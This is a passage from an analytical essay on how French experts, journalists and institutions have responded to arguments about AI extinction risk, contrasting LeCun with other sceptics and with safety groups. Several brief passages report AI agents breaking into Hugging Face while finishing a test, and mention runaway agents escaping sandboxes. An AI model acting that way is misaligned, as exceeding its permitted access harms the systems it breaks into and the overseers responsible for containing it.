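He was more concerned about accidents than one might expect from the book's title. From 2016 he worked with Thierry Berthier, a specialist in cyberdefence, and Olivier Kempf, a strategist, on a scenario in which AI systems cause a military crisis. As De Ganay and Gillot describe the scenario, the AI has no wish to harm anybody and doesn't understand its surroundings or its own actions. It uses only abilities that already exist or that armed forces are developing. The danger comes from a chain of human choices and automatic mechanisms, each harmless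 by itself.

A crisis of this kind need not threaten humanity's survival. But LeCun told Russell in 2019 that existential threats have to be designed as such, and Ganascia's scenario describes how a disaster could happen without anyone designing it. On this point Ganascia, the leading French critic of the singularity, is closer to Russell than to LeCun. He also called for serious thought about the limits to impose on future AI, in a conversation with *Le Monde* whose headline appears in CNRS's *Interview with Jean-Gabriel Ganascia* (2020).

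Personal influence can be unreliable, even between close colleagues. In the 1990s Ganascia and Vincent Corruble published joint research on how physicians might have discovered the causes of scurvy. Corruble stayed at the same university and is one of the six people with French affiliations who signed the extinction statement in 2023. Years of close collaboration with France's best-known critic of the singularity did not make him a sceptic, so we should hesitate to assume that a lecture by LeCun persuaded others.

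### Julia and the car that will never drive itself

Luc Julia's scepticism came from working in industry. He was a researcher at the CNRS and then spent nearly 25 years in Silicon Valley, according to *Artificial Intelligence is a Fantasy*, an IEN Europe interview from when he ran Samsung's AI laboratory in Paris. The French press usually introduces him as one of the inventors of Siri, Apple's voice assistant.

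Julia's claim that AI does not exist is mostly about the term. In *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas*, Julia (2019) traces what he calls an immense misunderstanding to the Dartmouth conference of 1956, which gave the field its name. In *Targeting intelligent AI regulation*, an interview for the Université de technologie de Compiègne, he said that the AI that doesn't exist is the kind that works like human intelligence. The systems people do build are tools for particular tasks, successors to Pascal's calculating machine and the abacus.

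One can reach Julia's view of machines without LeCun, who doesn't share it. The two differ most clearly on self-driving cars, an example both like to use. When Julia's book came out, Colombain (2019), in *L'intelligence artificielle n'existe pas et la voiture autonome n'existera jamais*, reported his prediction that the self-driving car would never exist. LeCun also complains that nobody has built one that works everywhere, but he proposes world models as the way to do it. Julia attributes the car's absence to the nature of machines, while LeCun sees an engineering problem that hasn't yet been solved. Driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American cities, which counts more against Julia's prediction than against LeCun's position.

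Julia and LeCun both fear the consequences of alarm. In *There is No Such Thing as Artificial Intelligence*, the abstract of a talk to computer graphics researchers, Julia blamed "a few charlatans" for making people believe that machines could one day take power. He warned that unrealistic promises might lead society to abandon AI research altogether. OPECST's rapporteurs had the same worry in 2017. People who have devoted their careers to AI naturally worry about this, which again points to a common cause.

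In 2019 the Conseil économique, social et environnemental (CESE), a consultative assembly that represents employers, unions and associations, questioned Julia for a study of AI it was preparing (*Questions à Luc Julia*, 2019). That was four years before he and LeCun sat on the AI Commission together, so Julia's scepticism could reach government without LeCun. Julia also favours regulating AI, provided that lawmakers do it intelligently.

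His position has a large gap as an answer to the extinction argument. The science podcast Interstices summarises it as the view that today's AI is a powerful tool but very different from its portrayal in popular culture. Both parts may be true, but a powerful tool can still do something its owner never wanted. For example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, regardless of whether they count as intelligent.

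### Devillers and the hundred engineers

Laurence Devillers worries about what AI does to the people who use it. She studies emotion in speech and how people relate to machines that talk, and for years she has written and spoken about manipulation, attachment to robots and the need for ethical rules. She would have been near the top of a list of French experts "worried about AI" long before ChatGPT.

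Devillers was also one of the sceptical voices in the 2017 report. A year earlier AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Devillers thought it excessive to say that a machine had beaten a man, and De Ganay and Gillot quote her judgment that the comparison was invalid because a hundred engineers were behind the machine. De Ganay and Gillot agreed, and added that any human beginner at the board game can talk and tell a cat from a dog, while AlphaGo could do neither.

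Devillers makes a good point that if a program does harm, the people who built it should not be able to escape responsibility by blaming the program. She uses this argument to ask for rules. LeCun says something similar when he blames badly designed sandboxes for the behaviour of runaway agents, but he does so to reassure people.

It works less well as an argument about power. None of the hundred engineers could have beaten Lee Sedol, and in 2017 a later version of the program learned the game without studying any human matches. The machine's abilities were no longer a copy of its makers' abilities. The remark about cats and dogs has become outdated even faster, because current models talk, recognise animals and prove theorems.

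Raja Chatila, a roboticist who then directed a Paris institute for intelligent systems, gave the rapporteurs a reason that has held up better. He said that a machine would need to perceive itself, make sense of a continuous flow of information and grasp the meaning of its own actions before it could have human-like intelligence. Robots in 2017 mostly couldn't predict the effects of their actions. His argument is quite close to LeCun's case for world models, closer than any other French argument in the report. But Chatila had spent decades working on robots that move about in the world, which is enough to explain why he noticed the problem without LeCun's influence.

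### Prophets and critics

French sociologists have tended to study fear of AI as a kind of talk. Dominique Cardon was already doing so in 2017, when the rapporteurs cited his view that belief in strong AI is anthropomorphic because it projects human ways of reasoning onto machines. In their 2022 study of the British and American press, he and Maxime Crépel described fears about robots as prophecies. That choice of word gives some idea of how two leading French scholars approached the subject, even though the newspapers weren't French.

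De Ganay and Gillot called theories of the singularity a dystopian prophetism that science cannot demonstrate, but nobody can demonstrate that the singularity won't happen either. They more or less treated a description of these theories as a refutation. A sociologist can legitimately map who makes a prophecy, in what vocabulary and about which distant date, without deciding whether it will come true. Climate predictions also have distant dates and humanity in general as the victim, and some of them are correct.

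Other French writers treat the same prophecies as ideology. An essay in La Vie des idées (2025), an online review that publishes academics, argues that words such as "intelligence" and "learning" implicitly describe machines in human terms. It links this language to transhumanism, the movement to surpass human nature through technology, which it describes as the main ideology of Silicon Valley and as serving Californian industry. Someone who holds this view will dismiss superintelligence, as LeCun does, but is unlikely to regard a vice-president of Facebook as an ally.

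The same combination of views appears in *Notre société poursuit sa fuite en avant sans s'interroger sur les risques*, an opinion piece in the newspaper *La Croix* by the philosopher Besnier, the mathematician Besse and the journalist Duquesne. They complain that after ChatGPT people rushed to invest in AI without asking about its dangers. They also reject the term "artificial intelligence", which they think has biased discussion since the 1950s. Their alarm about the technology and scepticism about its intelligence are close to the reverse of LeCun's position.

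In *L'IA, le brin d'herbe, la caresse et le regard*, the philosopher Bachimont (2020) describes AI as an artificial way of solving problems that require intelligence from humans, which leaves open whether the machine needs intelligence to solve them. He means this partly as a defence of what is human. It could also worry people, because if a machine can solve hard problems without being intelligent, its lack of intelligence no longer limits what it can do.

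Popular writers also made the case. In *Douze mythes de l'intelligence artificielle* (Opinions Libres, 2024), an edition of an older essay, the technology consultant Olivier Ezratty complains of a wave of hype since 2015. He describes professional forecasters who predict futures that are sometimes utopian but mostly dystopian, like much science fiction. So well before LeCun was most outspoken, French readers could find extinction fears dismissed by a symbolic AI researcher, a Samsung executive, several philosophers and a consultant, and they mostly disagreed with each other about why.

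That fits the origin account poorly, but it doesn't fit the common cause account very well either, because the sceptics had no single shared reason. They had common opponents, chiefly Kurzweil, Musk and Hawking, and many of them disliked that the argument had come from America and resembled a film plot. They could add LeCun's reasons to their own.

### The people he did not persuade

French people who fear extinction have generally had smaller platforms. When the AFCIA met the rapporteurs in 2017, it had a president and a website. The 2023 signatories held university posts and included a Turing Award winner, Joseph Sifakis, but signing a statement did not make them campaigners.

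The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a small non-profit in Paris, changed that when it started in 2024. It teaches, publishes and lobbies on the risks of advanced AI. Several of its founders came through EffiSciences, an association started among students of the écoles normales supérieures, the elite colleges that train many French mathematicians and researchers. Their background counts against one of the proposed common causes, that rigorous mathematical schooling made French people impatient with talk of extinction. These students should have been among the most impatient, yet some of them built an organisation to prevent extinction.

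CeSIA is now heard in some of the same places as LeCun's arguments. It helped to launch the call for international red lines at the United Nations, it paid for a national opinion poll, and journalists went to it for criticism of the Paris Call. No such organisation existed in 2016, when LeCun was at the Collège de France.

Pause IA, the French branch of PauseAI, is more confrontational. PauseAI started in the Netherlands in 2023 and wants a halt by international treaty. In its counter-report on the AI Commission, Pause IA answered LeCun mainly by questioning who had appointed him and whom he worked for. LeCun uses the same sort of argument about Amodei, and it has the same weakness here because it can't show whether LeCun's guardrails would work.

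Neither organisation has had a confrontation with him as prominent as the Munk Debate in Toronto in June 2023, where LeCun and the American computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued against Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark. The share of the audience who thought that AI research posed an existential threat fell from 67 to 64 per cent. Mitchell was partly responsible for the shift, and people who buy tickets to a debate tend to arrive with opinions, but three points is still a small change for an audience that heard LeCun in person. If he did influence French experts, he would have needed to repeat his arguments over years.

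University researchers have taken up the subject too. In *IA, quo vadis ?* (July 2026), Andler and Khamassi, a philosopher and a researcher in cognitive science, devote a chapter to extremely powerful AI and autonomous robots. They ask what current systems can do and how far their successors will go, and the chapter is about the second question. The two questions are separate, since someone can find today's machines overrated and still worry about later ones.

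### September 2026

Around 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of playing with people's lives. Baba Aissa (2026), in *Il démissionne et accuse les géants de l'IA*, reported on the French technology site Numerama that his posts had been seen tens of millions of times within hours. The resignation offered a rough natural experiment, since French journalists and experts would have needed LeCun then if they had been relying on him for their views on extinction.

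The evidence on French sceptics before LeCun is thin but suggestive. In August 2026 the CEA, France's atomic and alternative energy commission, which also does a lot of computing research, published an explanation of the OpenAI agents' break-in. Its half-joking title, *Les grands modèles de langage sont-ils (aussi) des hackeurs ?*, means "Are large language models hackers (too)?" The CEA was trying to calm readers by explaining how the systems work, and it turned to its own expert, Cédric Gouy-Pailler, who runs an AI programme there.

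The first French reports after Coxon resigned treated him as a serious witness. Rochefort (2026), in *Un chercheur démissionne, alarmé par les risques d'une IA hors de contrôle*, wrote on the site Clubic that one of Coxon's colleagues had backed him, and called the predictions extremely worrying. An Agence France-Presse story, published in Quebec by Noovo Info as *Elles «jouent avec nos vies»* (2026), gave prominence to Coxon's insistence that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this is no marketing stunt. Mensch had been telling French audiences nearly the opposite all year.

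LeCun entered the coverage about three weeks later, after the American magazine *Fortune* published his interview on 1 October. The French developers' site Developpez reported it under the headline *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*. The article contrasts his "engineering optimism" and support for open source with Amodei's alarm and wish for strict regulation. French editors still found LeCun worth a headline, but he appeared as one of two opposed figures in an American dispute, and readers had already had three weeks to take Coxon seriously.

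Forlini found his position unchanged, and there is no reason to think anyone in France expected it to change. A more interesting question is whether people who shared his conclusion began to doubt it.

In *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?*, a newsletter of 15 September, the French journalist Rémi Noyon (2026) describes joking that week with colleagues who, like him, were against the "doomers". He was unsure whether they could really rule out the *Terminator* hypothesis, and wondered if their scepticism was short-sighted or a kind of misplaced disdain.

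Noyon drew a comparison with climate change. Many of the people who offered early reassurance about the climate were geologists, who were used to explaining everything by long cycles and enormous natural forces. Some had ties to the fossil fuel industry, and they were slow to accept that people could alter the atmosphere. Noyon applied the comparison to himself and to his amused embarrassment at American developers who say they are building a god in a box. It fits LeCun at least as well, because he has watched several waves of AI hype come and go and has spent most of his career in the industry.

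Noyon's essay also lists what he saw as the usual complaints of French sceptics: that nobody can define artificial general intelligence, and that talk of the apocalypse distracts from a financial bubble, the deskilling of work, concentrated wealth, the footprint of data centres and military uses. He cites the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, for the claim that predictions of imminent superintelligence keep investment flowing. He does not list LeCun's central arguments, that AI lacks a survival instinct and that language models are limited. Noyon seems to have been a left-wing sceptic, and he links his doubt to that week's talk of a pause and the increasingly urgent statements of Amodei and others.

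He admitted his doubt but did not change sides. He argued that the worried writers keep moving from one claim to another. Their examples are familiar threats that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks and engineered viruses, but they conclude that a sentient superintelligence will choose to sweep humanity aside. In the first case AI takes part in struggles between people, like the gods of a polytheistic religion, while in the second it is like a single god above them all. He then made fun of a plan from the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, in which China and the United States build data centres within range of each other's missiles so that either can destroy the other's.

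The complaint about sliding is fair for much of the literature, but Noyon's two cases, AI serving a malicious person and AI as a sentient god, leave out the one that had just happened. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were finishing a test. Russell's argument has always been about machines of that sort, and a sceptic who considers only Noyon's two cases will not anticipate them.

French institutions moved a little toward AI safety during the same weeks. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reported on 1 October that Inria was putting €13.5 million into research on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems. Inria had co-founded the chair that LeCun held when he reassured the public in 2016. Coxon can't have prompted the programme, because one of that size takes longer than three weeks to prepare. People who care only about reliability could also support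 it. Three days before the November meeting that produced the Paris Call, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) used "raout", an old-fashioned word for a society party, in its headline, which suggests that not everyone in Paris had begun to take AI safety seriously.

A handful of articles can't show how often French newspapers quoted LeCun before and after September. That would require comparing the share of items on AI risk that quote him in the same newspapers and stations over, say, the three months before Coxon's resignation and the three months after. Even this comparison would be less clear because the summer's break-in had already changed the discussion before the resignation.

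Devillers is the French expert whose case most deserves further study. On 4 December, *Sans garde-fous, on va vers des risques majeurs* (Jourdin, 2026) presented her interview with Public Sénat, the Senate's television channel, under her warning that without guardrails we are heading for major risks. The programme's questions included whether AI could escape its creators and whether machines would become more intelligent than humans. In 2017 she had thought it excessive even to say that a machine could beat a man at Go. She may have changed her mind about what machines can do, or by "major risks" she may have meant the manipulation and dependence that she has warned about throughout her career.
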